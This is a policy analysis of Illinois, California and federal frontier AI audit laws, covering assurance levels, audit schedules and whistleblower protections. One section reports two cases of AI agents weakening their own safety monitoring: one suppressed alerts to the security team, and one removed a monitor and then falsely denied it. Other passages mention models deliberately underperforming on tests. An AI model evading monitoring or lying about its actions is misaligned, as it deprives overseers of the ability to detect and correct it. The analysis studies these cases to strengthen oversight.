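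If crossing a threshold brings a longer and more intrusive audit, a developer has an incentive to decide that its model falls just short. An outside tester should therefore decide, and should count doubtful cases as crossings. Even then, a model might deliberately underperform in the test. Auditors properly investigate that possibility only at AAL-2 and above, so an AAL-1 review is a poor way to decide who needs an AAL-2 audit. The design also makes budgeting difficult, because a company may not learn until shortly before a release that it needs several more months of auditing.

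The last option is to order a deeper audit after a critical safety incident, a major release or a credible internal complaint. This uses scarce experts where something has changed or gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments of this kind, but only for very large developers. The bill does not mention complaints, though its general reference to "significant changes in risk" might cover some. Illinois has no such power.

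Triggers have their own drawbacks. Auditors would have to keep staff free for urgent work, and companies would pay for that. Companies may also become reluctant to call something an incident if reporting it leads to an audit. Complaints need a quick filter, because a rival or an angry former employee could otherwise start an expensive audit with a vague email. An official could ask whether the complaint identifies a specific model, document or date that an auditor could check. Triggers can add to regular audits but cannot replace them, because many failures come to light only when somebody is already looking.

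### One schedule for a growing developer

The four designs work better together. In the schedule below, size sets a minimum level of assurance, capability can raise that level early, and events bring in an auditor between regular reports. The levels and dollar figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Yearly AAL-1 review of its most capable model |
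| At least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly AAL-2 audit of the company |
| At least $10 billion in such spending, or a model that at least doubles novices' success in a simulated biological attack | Continuing AAL-2 assessment with a report every six months, rising to AAL-3 once that is feasible |
| Critical safety incident, major release or credible internal complaint | AAL-2 review of the affected models and safeguards, starting within 30 days |

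Fir, another invented company, trains its first frontier model in March 2029. It has spent $400 million on AI development and sold almost nothing, so neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would require an audit. Under the schedule, it gets a three-week AAL-1 review, which finds no sign that the model can reliably help a novice with a biological weapon. The reviewer relies on Fir's statement that the version on the API is the one it will release. Even a young company can afford the $600,000 review, which adds less than half a per cent to the cost of training. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running 25,000 chips for 116 days to reach 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

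Fir passes $1 billion in spending in June 2030 and hires an AAL-2 auditor. The auditor picks 12 of the company's 60 safety tests and reruns them. In one rerun, the model scores 31 per cent on a set of dangerous tasks, but the score in Fir's file is 18 per cent. The logs show that Fir's team ran the test three times and kept the lowest score. An AAL-1 reviewer would have read the file and accepted the 18 per cent score.

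In January 2031, Fir tests a new model on a simulated biological attack. Twelve of 40 novices succeed with the model, compared with two of 40 without it. This sixfold increase moves Fir to the top tier, although it has spent only $3 billion. Its auditor finds the safeguards adequate, provided a biological filter stays on for every customer.

Three months later, an engineer tells the regulator that Fir switched the filter off for one large client, naming the client and the date. A targeted review begins the following week. The configuration logs show the filter was off for nine days, and the auditor withdraws the January finding until Fir restores the filter and changes who can disable it.

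When Fir's spending reaches $10 billion in 2032, its obligations under the schedule do not change. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Fir would get its first adequacy assessment only around then, and only if its revenue had also passed $5 billion. Before that assessment, it would have had only a yearly compliance audit.

The schedule is more complicated than the Illinois rule, and a regulator would have to define and update the capability test. The schedule would also send auditors to companies that neither American text covers. If there were too few auditors at first, the yearly AAL-1 reviews of small developers would be the ones to postpone.

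### How quickly findings age

The growth in AI models' *time horizons* is a rough guide to how quickly an audit's findings go out of date. A model's time horizon measures its capability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

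At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, or about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve. If the best model at one annual audit could handle tasks that take a person eight hours, the best model at the next could handle tasks that take 80 hours, or two working weeks.

The gap is longer in practice, because reports take time to write and publish. Suppose an auditor stops collecting evidence at the end of January and delivers the report at the end of February, and the developer uses its full 30 days before publishing. If the next audit follows the same timetable, the public will still be relying on the January evidence 14 months later, by which time the horizon would have grown about fifteenfold.

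The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at around seven months from 2019 to 2025, which would mean growth of only about 3.3 times a year. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Progress is also uneven. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times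 as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the ageing calculation, which depends only on the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which weakens the calculation.

A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous. The calculation is best read as a warning about findings that a company's best model *cannot* do something. Such a finding goes out of date when the company trains a better model or gives the old one better tools, whereas a finding that two senior officers must approve each release may hold for years. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend yearly or half-yearly checks of governance and security, a review whenever a company trains or releases an important model, and automated monitoring of settings that can change overnight. The less frequent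 checks are also relatively cheap. The 2025 paper on internal audit rates the cost of governance reviews as low because they can use established methods and need little special equipment.

### Conditions that keep a finding valid

Auditors can limit the damage by stating what each conclusion depends on. For example, an auditor could write that Fir's safeguards were adequate on 15 January for a named version of the model, with the biological filter on for every customer and no connection to laboratory equipment. If Fir later connects the model to a robotic laboratory, anyone who knows about the connection can see that the finding no longer applies. They could not tell this from a finding that said only "Fir's safeguards are adequate."

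Brundage and colleagues call these *validity conditions*, and want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when one fails. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI companies change their products far more often than airlines do, and there is no agreement on how large a change should prompt an auditor to look again. If every adjustment counted, Fir's certificate would lapse several times a week and customers would start to ignore it. A workable list would name the few changes most likely to matter, such as a new model version, a weaker filter or access to a powerful new tool.

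Someone also has to notice the change. The company can promise to report it, but it might have made the change quietly. Continuous monitoring lets the auditor detect changes without relying on the company's reports. A program might send the public model the same few hundred questions every hour and alert the auditor when the pattern of answers shifts. This would work well if Fir switched off a filter for everyone, but it would miss a filter switched off for one client. It also wouldn't cover a model used internally unless the auditor had a feed from the company's own systems.

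The supplemental reports that the FRONTIER Act requires for very large developers are a legal form of expiry. The bill also requires auditors applying for a licence to explain how their tests will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the tests become obsolete. The compliance audits in Illinois and in the federal bill have no such rules. A developer in Illinois could remove half of the controls its auditor praised and leave the report on its website until the next one arrived, provided it did not mislead the public about its current compliance. Legislators could require the auditor to list in the report the conditions under which its findings remain valid, and require the developer to post a notice beside the report within a few days of breaking one.

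### Requiring levels that are not yet feasible

Nobody yet knows how to perform an AAL-3 audit, which is a good reason not to require one now. Companies would be unable to comply or, worse, auditors under deadline pressure might sell AAL-2 work labeled as AAL-3. Readers would then trust the report more than if the law had required a lower level.

Phasing the levels in avoids much of this. Under a bill published by the New York State Senate, large developers could use only verifiers accredited by a state office from 1 January 2029, and the office would review its rules every year to reflect changes in the market for verifiers, gaps in verification and new science about catastrophic risk. A statute could phase in assurance levels in the same way. It could require AAL-2 from the start for the largest developers and have the regulator publish a finding each year on whether AAL-3 was feasible.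 The duty to meet AAL-3 would begin 12 months after the regulator found that it was.

But a duty that applies only once it is feasible may never apply. Developers have little reason to pay for tools that let outsiders examine them more closely, and Brundage and colleagues' dates for the higher levels assume that significant investment begins soon. The law should therefore require the largest developers to take part in trials in the meantime, starting with parts of AAL-3 that an auditor could attempt separately, such as compute accounting for the biggest training runs. If the regulator found that AAL-3 was still infeasible, it would have to publish what was missing and which trial would address it.

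Auditors should also report the level of assurance they reached and explain any shortfall, so that readers can tell whether the missing work was technically impossible or the company obstructed it. Financial auditors already have rules for clients that withhold evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A developer that denied its auditor access to the training logs would then get a worse report than one whose logs nobody yet had the tools to verify.

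A domestic audit law should not require AAL-4 yet. It depends on chips and record-keeping systems that few companies could install on their own, and Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary. Public funding for research would do more to make AAL-4 achievable than a legal requirement that every developer would fail.

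## Transparency duties as the basis of an audit

Most of what an auditor checks in Illinois comes from documents that California already required developers to write. The Illinois audit clause is about 500 words long and relies on definitions written for other purposes, so a state with a transparency law could add an audit quickly. But weaknesses in the transparency law would then also weaken the audit. California's legislators introduced some of the weaknesses in their law in 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

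### What Illinois copied and what it added

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten topics for a frontier AI framework. The Illinois General Assembly used the same ten topics in the same order and wording, and much of the rest of its text also matches California's.

| Provision | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
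| Frontier AI framework | Ten topics; yearly review | The same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Seven basic facts; for large developers, four summaries about risk | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | The same four, in the same words |
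| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, with a good-faith exception | The same |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

The machine-readable format is a small change, but its stated purpose in the act is to help verify claims about models. An auditor could use a program to check every published score against the company's test logs. But the act doesn't prescribe a common format, so comparing companies will take more work.

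Illinois also starts the reporting period at a point an auditor can identify. Under SB 53, a company might argue that it "discovered" an incident only when its investigation ended. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the company's emails should show roughly when that was.

Illinois's audit clause comes from California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill already contained the requirements for a signed report, an assessment of internal controls and the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois added rules about auditors' methods and finances, but dropped the attorney general's right to see the unredacted report on request.

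The audit clause also requires less in Illinois than it did in SB 1047. Both texts call for an audit of compliance with the requirements of "this section". In SB 1047, that section required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor would have had to judge the safeguards themselves. Illinois put nearly the same clause into a section based on SB 53, where a developer's main duty is to follow its own framework. Dogwood, with its 90 per cent threshold for biological danger, can pass the Illinois audit but would have struggled to show reasonable care under SB 1047.

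SB 1047 would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act requires this, so an auditor who wants to rerun an earlier test may find that nobody kept the prompts or settings. Adding a sentence to the Illinois act that requires these records would fix this.

### What each duty gives an auditor

The framework supplies the criteria, including some that determine when other duties apply. Suppose Elm, the company with the stricter biological threshold, treats a model as substantially modified once further training adds 10 per cent to its original compute. If the original run took 2 × 10^26 operations, the model counts as substantially modified after another 2 × 10^25. The auditor can use the training logs to find the day further training reached that amount, then check that Elm published a new transparency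 report by the time it released the modified version.

Transparency reports give auditors claims to test. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor could confirm the count in an afternoon, but would need longer to find out whether the monitor that raised the flags was equally good at catching such behaviour in both models.

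The comparison could mislead if the monitor catches a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than the other's. Suppose it flagged Sol 200 times and Astra 100 times, with no false alarms. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's, each model misbehaved 250 times. The published figure would be accurate, but Astra would be no improvement on Sol. To rule this out, the auditor could plant known examples of misbehaviour in both models' records and see how many the monitor found in each.

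Incident reports help an auditor see how a company's controls work when something goes wrong, and not only on the ordinary days that a routine sample covers. The report to the state need only contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, but the auditor can start from it to trace who noticed the problem, whom they told, and whether the company followed the response plan in its framework. A careful auditor would also ask about events that the company considered reporting but did not, since these show how it decides what to report.

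Summaries of internal-use risk give an auditor evidence about models that the company has not released. A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, so a model used only inside the company may never have one. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, but this produces no evidence if the company made no assessment. An auditor can check for such gaps by listing the models in the company's access logs and asking about any that the summaries omit. The framework must explain how the company assesses internal use, so a missing assessment may itself be a deviation from the framework.

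Because false or misleading statements are banned, an auditor's findings can have legal consequences. Suppose Dogwood claims in its transparency report that its filters stop 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The auditor finds that Dogwood tested the filters only in English and that they stop 70 per cent of attempts in other languages. The badly designed test would be embarrassing even without the ban, but because of the ban Dogwood may also have broken Section 10, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty under the bill as passed by the Illinois General Assembly.

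Dogwood could defend the original claim by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence becomes much weaker once Dogwood has read the auditor's report. If the 99 per cent figure is still on its website a month later, Dogwood can hardly say it did not know. But a developer with a clean audit can cite it as evidence that its claims were reasonable, so a careless auditor could make a false statement harder to punish.

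### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) weakened systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One suppressed alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor, then falsely told the user it had not.

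*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

Nothing in these accounts involves stolen weights, injury or disaster, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, which has five elements, could apply.

| Element in the Illinois definition | Agent that suppressed alerts | Agent that removed its monitor |
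|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Depends on training compute | Depends on training compute |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | None reported | Arguably, the false denial |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | It weakened monitoring, but its purpose is unclear | It removed monitoring, but the denial came afterwards |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Yes, an internal coding job | Yes, an internal coding job |
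| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Not shown | Not shown |

The false denial is the best evidence of deception. But a model can give a false account of its work by mistake, and the act does not specify whether "deceptive techniques" require intent. Under a strict reading, the model must get round its monitoring by deception, so a later lie doesn't count. A looser reading includes the lie because hiding the monitor's removal helps to keep it off.

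The last element is the hardest to meet. The risk may have risen, because an unmonitored agent could do more damage before anyone noticed. But the statute concerns more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no public information connects these coding jobs to harm on that scale. The first case therefore does not appear to be a critical safety incident, and the second probably isn't one either.

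An earlier version of SB 53 might have led to a different answer. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California Legislature defines this kind of incident without requiring materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, the second case would have depended mainly on what counts as deception.

California's reporting duty was already in force when OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October, but Illinois's does not begin until January 2027. If the case had qualified, California would have required a report by 21 October, while a 72-hour limit running from the discovery would have expired on 9 October. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot readily check whether a company sent one.

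An auditor would have plenty to examine even if neither case was reportable. The framework must describe how a developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. An auditor working under the Illinois act could ask:

- how long each agent ran without full monitoring, and what it did in that time;
- how staff found out, and how quickly they restored the safeguards;
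- how many other agents had run unmonitored, since The Korea Times reports several more cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off;
- who decided whether the cases were reportable, and on what grounds;
- whether the next summary of internal-use risk mentioned them.

The auditor could also compare the cases with the company's public statements. In the overview for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it was deploying misalignment monitoring broadly and that the model was better at respecting safety and security boundaries. Two cases do not disprove a claim about average behaviour. But an auditor, unlike a reader of the overview, could find out what share of internal agents the monitoring covered in October.

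### Old compromises in a new audit

California narrowed its definitions at a time when the definitions determined only what companies had to disclose. Illinois, which requires audits, has since copied them, so they now also limit what an auditor can treat as a failure.

In the July 2025 version of SB 53, for example, any unauthorised access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident. By September, it counted only if it led to death or bodily injury. The September committee analysis for the California Legislature lists limiting incidents to those that cause actual harm among the changes made to answer opponents. If a thief copied Dogwood's weights and had not yet hurt anyone, the auditor would have no incident report to start from. The auditor might still find the theft by looking in the right place while checking Dogwood's cybersecurity promises.

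The gap is wider for cyberattacks. The July version counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The enacted laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network and write the attack code, with a gang member approving each step. Even if the attack did $2 billion in damage, it would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because a human supervised it. Dogwood's framework could omit this kind of misuse and still cover all ten topics.

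Copying California's definitions lets a company that operates in both California and Illinois keep one set of documents, and courts in one state can learn from decisions in the other. Rewriting every term might also reopen arguments that took California two years to settle. Illinois could have kept the common definitions and told auditors to look at a few extra events, such as any theft of model weights, without changing what companies had to report to the state.

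A more general problem is that the California and Illinois laws leave room for promises too vague for an auditor to test. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail". The enacted version requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic, and Illinois copied that wording.

An earlier version of SB 53, which still included an audit, required the auditor to check whether the company followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. Illinois kept only the first check. An auditor applying professional standards might raise a lack of clarity anyway, but a statutory duty to check for it would be better. The audit report could then list each unclear passage, and the company would have to clarify it or defend it in public.

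### The incentive to promise less

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, said that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them, and "then they will have to follow them". Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes her calling this the basis of the bill. Holding companies to protocols they write themselves also gives them an incentive to promise less.

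A company could do this without dropping any of the ten topics. It could promise to investigate an alert "promptly" instead of within 48 hours, or describe what it currently does without promising to continue. It could also move a promise from the framework to a separate policy, which would be the hardest change to notice because the promise would still be on the company's website.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It accompanied six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI promises more here than the law requires, since the statutory duty covers far fewer events. But if OpenAI does not include the process in its frontier AI framework, an Illinois auditor will not have to check whether the company follows it. OpenAI faced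 no audit when it published the document, so keeping it separate is not evidence that the company was trying to avoid one. However, a company that wanted to keep its promises out of an audit could put them in a separate document like this.

Public scrutiny counters the incentive, and California has made that scrutiny easier. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish and justify any material change to their frontier AI frameworks within 30 days. The same duty begins in Illinois two years later. Anyone studying the effect can therefore compare successive versions of a framework and read the company's reasons for the changes.

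A useful measure would be how many commitments an outsider could check, such as those with a number, a deadline, a named role or a defined event. If these became rarer while the frameworks stayed the same length, that would suggest companies were writing them to pass audits. The timing would help separate the effect of audits from the effect of California's penalties, which already apply. Changes made because of audits should cluster in late 2027, just before the Illinois mandate begins. Companies would delete some commitments for innocent reasons, such as a test becoming obsolete.

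SB 1047 dealt more directly with the incentive to promise less. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its safety protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that promised less than its rivals would therefore have had an easier audit but a weaker defence in court. Under the Illinois act, such a company gets the easier audit without weakening its defence in this way.

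Illinois could restore some of the pressure without adopting SB 1047's standard of care. It could require the auditor to compare each framework with the previous year's and list every commitment the company had removed, weakened or moved elsewhere. The auditor will already have both versions, so the comparison would take little extra work. The first audit should use as its baseline the framework the company published under California law at the start of 2027, so that it covers the changes most likely to escape notice.

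## Whistleblower protections as a check on audits

An auditor who compares a developer's framework with its test logs can find a broken commitment only if there is some record of it. Employees often know about things that nobody wrote down, or that somebody removed from the records before the audit. California and Illinois both protect certain employees who report dangers or violations at AI developers, but neither state's AI act lists auditors among the people they may tell.

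### What employees know

Suppose a developer plans five biological tests for a new model but has time for only three. The night before release, a manager edits the plan to list only those three. The auditor then finds a plan with three tests and three results, all properly dated. The auditor would see the edit if they asked for the document's version history, but the scientist assigned to the fourth test already knows it was never run.

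An Illinois auditor's right to see materials helps little if the auditor doesn't know a particular memo exists. Pressure on staff is even harder to find in written records. A release form may carry both required signatures without showing that one signatory refused twice and signed only after her manager told her the launch date would not move.

An employee usually sees only part of the company. She may misunderstand why a manager cancelled a test, or she may dislike the manager. An auditor can check her account against the logs and find out whether other teams also cancelled tests.

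### Who uncovers corporate fraud

There are no Illinois audits to study yet, so the best evidence comes from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who exposed them. They credited employees with 17 per cent of detections, journalists and industry regulators with 13 per cent each, auditors with 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7 per cent.

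In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or losing responsibilities after speaking up. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Employees uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where those who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Neither the California nor the Illinois AI act offers a reward.

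The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a wider gap in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, which drew on its members' reports of 1,921 cases. Employees' tips exposed roughly 22 per cent of the frauds (about half of the 43 per cent exposed by all tips), while external audits exposed 3 per cent. However, most of the cases involved theft from an employer, which outside auditors are not mainly hired to find.

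Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered. If an auditor makes a company correct its accounts before publication, the case never enters the sample, so the figures understate what auditors achieve. They may also understate how much AI auditors would need information from employees. A financial auditor can check a company's cash against its bank's records, but an AI auditor may have no outside record to check when a developer says it ran a safety test.

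### The California and Illinois rules

The two states' rules share most of their wording. Both forbid a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting information that she has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. A *covered employee* is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers also may not use contracts or policies to prevent these reports, and must tell covered employees about their rights.

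Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on their investigation and response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

The main differences are in the details and in each state's general whistleblower law, which still applies.

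| | California Legislature's *CA SB53* | Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose dangers a covered employee may report | Any foundation model of a frontier developer | Frontier models only |
| Protected outside recipients | Attorney general; federal authorities | The same, plus the state's emergency management agency |
| What other employees may report under general law | Violations of law | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers |
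| Special rules for retaliation lawsuits | Yes | None in the AI act |

California's wider definition lets a covered employee at a frontier developer report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the framework and transparency report don't have to cover that model.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone working on information security, because California's whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property loss. A narrow reading might include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. The broad reading is harder to defend in Illinois, where a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury.

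The distinction matters less in Illinois. Suppose one of Dogwood's data engineers thinks its 90 per cent threshold for biological danger is reckless. Dogwood is following its framework, so she has no violation to report, and California's general law would not protect her if she warned the attorney general. A colleague on the biosecurity team would probably qualify as a covered employee. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would protect either of them, because it covers any employee who believes in good faith that a company's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

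The Institute for Law & AI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use California's internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim under the AI act. An employee who sends a sincere but poorly founded report may therefore have no claim if the company identifies her. Illinois's general law largely avoids this problem, since good faith is enough for a report to a supervisor or board member.

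California gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from reporting. If she wins, the court may award her legal fees.

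The Illinois AI act has none of these provisions. It gives employees no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry civil penalties. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### Smaller developers

The retaliation ban applies to every frontier developer, but the internal reporting channel and the Illinois audit are required only of large ones. Birch, the hypothetical company with a powerful model but only $200 million in revenue, is barred from retaliating against a safety researcher who reports it. But Birch doesn't have to give her an internal reporting channel or undergo an audit that could check her claims.

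If the audit requirement covered every frontier developer, an auditor would have little to check at Birch, because Birch has no duty to write a framework. The auditor could check the basic facts in Birch's transparency reports in an hour, then spend the rest of the visit looking for false statements about catastrophic risk, with employees pointing out doubtful ones. This would have some value, but the auditor could check whether Birch tested its model properly only if the legislature extended the framework duty as well.

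The extra burden might fall on very few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. By that count, the wider rule would have added one audit, though the true number may have been higher.

The legislature could also extend the internal channel to small developers, which would be cheaper, but on a safety team of six, it would be easy to guess who made an anonymous report. Birch's employees therefore need someone they trust outside the company to report to, even more than Alder's do.

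### Telling the auditor

Illinois law protects some disclosures to auditors, perhaps by accident. SB 315 added a clause to the general Whistleblower Act that protects an employee who discloses "any violation" of the AI act in good faith. The clause doesn't specify a recipient, so read literally it covers disclosures to an auditor or a newspaper. An older clause covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, which would include an audit firm. But that supervisor must tell the employer about the disclosure, so this route doesn't suit an employee who wants to keep it from the employer.

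These clauses may not protect the people who know most. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Illinois courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply to events elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California law, which protects reports to government agencies, supervisors and colleagues with authority to investigate. An outside auditor is none of these, so she could risk her job by answering an Illinois auditor's questions candidly.

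Contractors have even less protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, yet California's rules cover only employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The Illinois provisions also refer to employees, so a genuinely independent contractor probably isn't covered there either.

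An auditor's own staff can also see wrongdoing. Suppose a junior auditor learns that her firm, to keep a client, didn't report that Dogwood's tests were missing. The retaliation bans in the two AI acts bind the developer, not the audit firm. Illinois's new clause is broader, because it applies to any employer and covers violations by others. It would protect her if she reported in good faith that Dogwood had broken its framework. It arguably also covers a report about the audit itself, since the act requires auditors to follow accepted standards.

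But Illinois also lets Dogwood impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor, with no express exception for reports to officials. An audit firm that feared a lawsuit might tell its staff to say nothing. The legislature could remove the doubt by listing auditors as recipients of protected reports, extending the retaliation ban to audit firms and contractors, and stating that no confidentiality agreement prevents a report to the attorney general. California would also have to list auditors as recipients, even though it doesn't require audits itself.

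### The missing federal section

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has no protection for whistleblowers. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none on the subject. The bill would create a confidential way for any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, which an employee could use. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

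A commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that an employee could lose her job for using this mechanism. It proposes restoring the whistleblower section of the June draft, the Great American AI Act. That section covered current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. It mainly protected reports of violations of federal law, though a cross-reference to the civil-service whistleblower statute might have extended it to reports of serious public dangers.

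Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a worker could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court. A worker who won would be reinstated with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, including by requiring arbitration. The draft protected reports to regulators, members of Congress and people inside the company, but it too omitted outside auditors.

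State protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the summary does not list whistleblower rules among the subjects states could no longer legislate on. But if the act displaced Illinois's framework duty, an employee could no longer report a violation of that duty and would have to rely on general whistleblower law to report a violation of the federal one.

A separate federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It covers reports of AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations, and the House version expressly protects independent contractors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support and that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and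 non-disclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from speaking.

The Senate bill went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it there in July 2026. The bill has the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley joined together

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. At WorldCom, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper had found $3.8 billion in wrongly recorded expenses that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed.

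The act makes a listed company's audit committee, a group of independent directors on its board, responsible for overseeing the outside auditor. The committee must also set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. So the directors who hear that a manager has hidden a loss also question the auditor about it. Auditing standards require the auditor, in turn, to ask about any tips the committee has received.

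Sarbanes-Oxley also forbids a company's officers and directors to coerce or mislead its auditor, and protects employees from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protection extends to employees of a public company's private contractors. The majority had outside accountants and lawyers partly in mind, because some of them had seen what was happening at Enron.

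Illinois has most of the same provisions but does not link them. Directors receive employees' reports every quarter, but nobody has to show those reports to the auditor. The ban on materially false statements about compliance probably covers lying to an auditor, but the act does not forbid pressuring one. It also does not require independent directors to handle complaints, so a complaint could go to the executives who approved the release in question.

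Sarbanes-Oxley is an imperfect model. Its retaliation section does not name outside auditors among the recipients of protected reports, so employees who report to an auditor have to argue that the auditor counts as someone working for the company with authority to investigate. The law also concerns fraud on investors, so a skipped biological test would matter only if the company had misled its shareholders about it, and many AI developers have no public shareholders.

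### Four roles for the auditor

An auditor could begin by testing the developer's internal whistleblower channel. Illinois does not require the audit to cover the channel, but the channel's rules are easy to check. The auditor could send a test complaint with one independent director's knowledge and see whether the monthly updates arrive. The auditor could also compare the channel's log with the papers the board received and ask about any missing reports. An empty log would not prove that there were no problems, since employees may not trust the channel.

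Private interviews would probably uncover more. The auditor should choose the employees, keep managers and company lawyers out of the room, and ask everyone the same questions, such as whether anybody had asked them to skip, repeat or reword a test. Suppose five of Dogwood's 100 safety staff know about the missing tests. Interviewing 20 people at random gives a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, and interviewing 40 raises it to 93 per cent. The employees who know must also be willing to talk, so interviews will work poorly until the law protects what employees tell an auditor.

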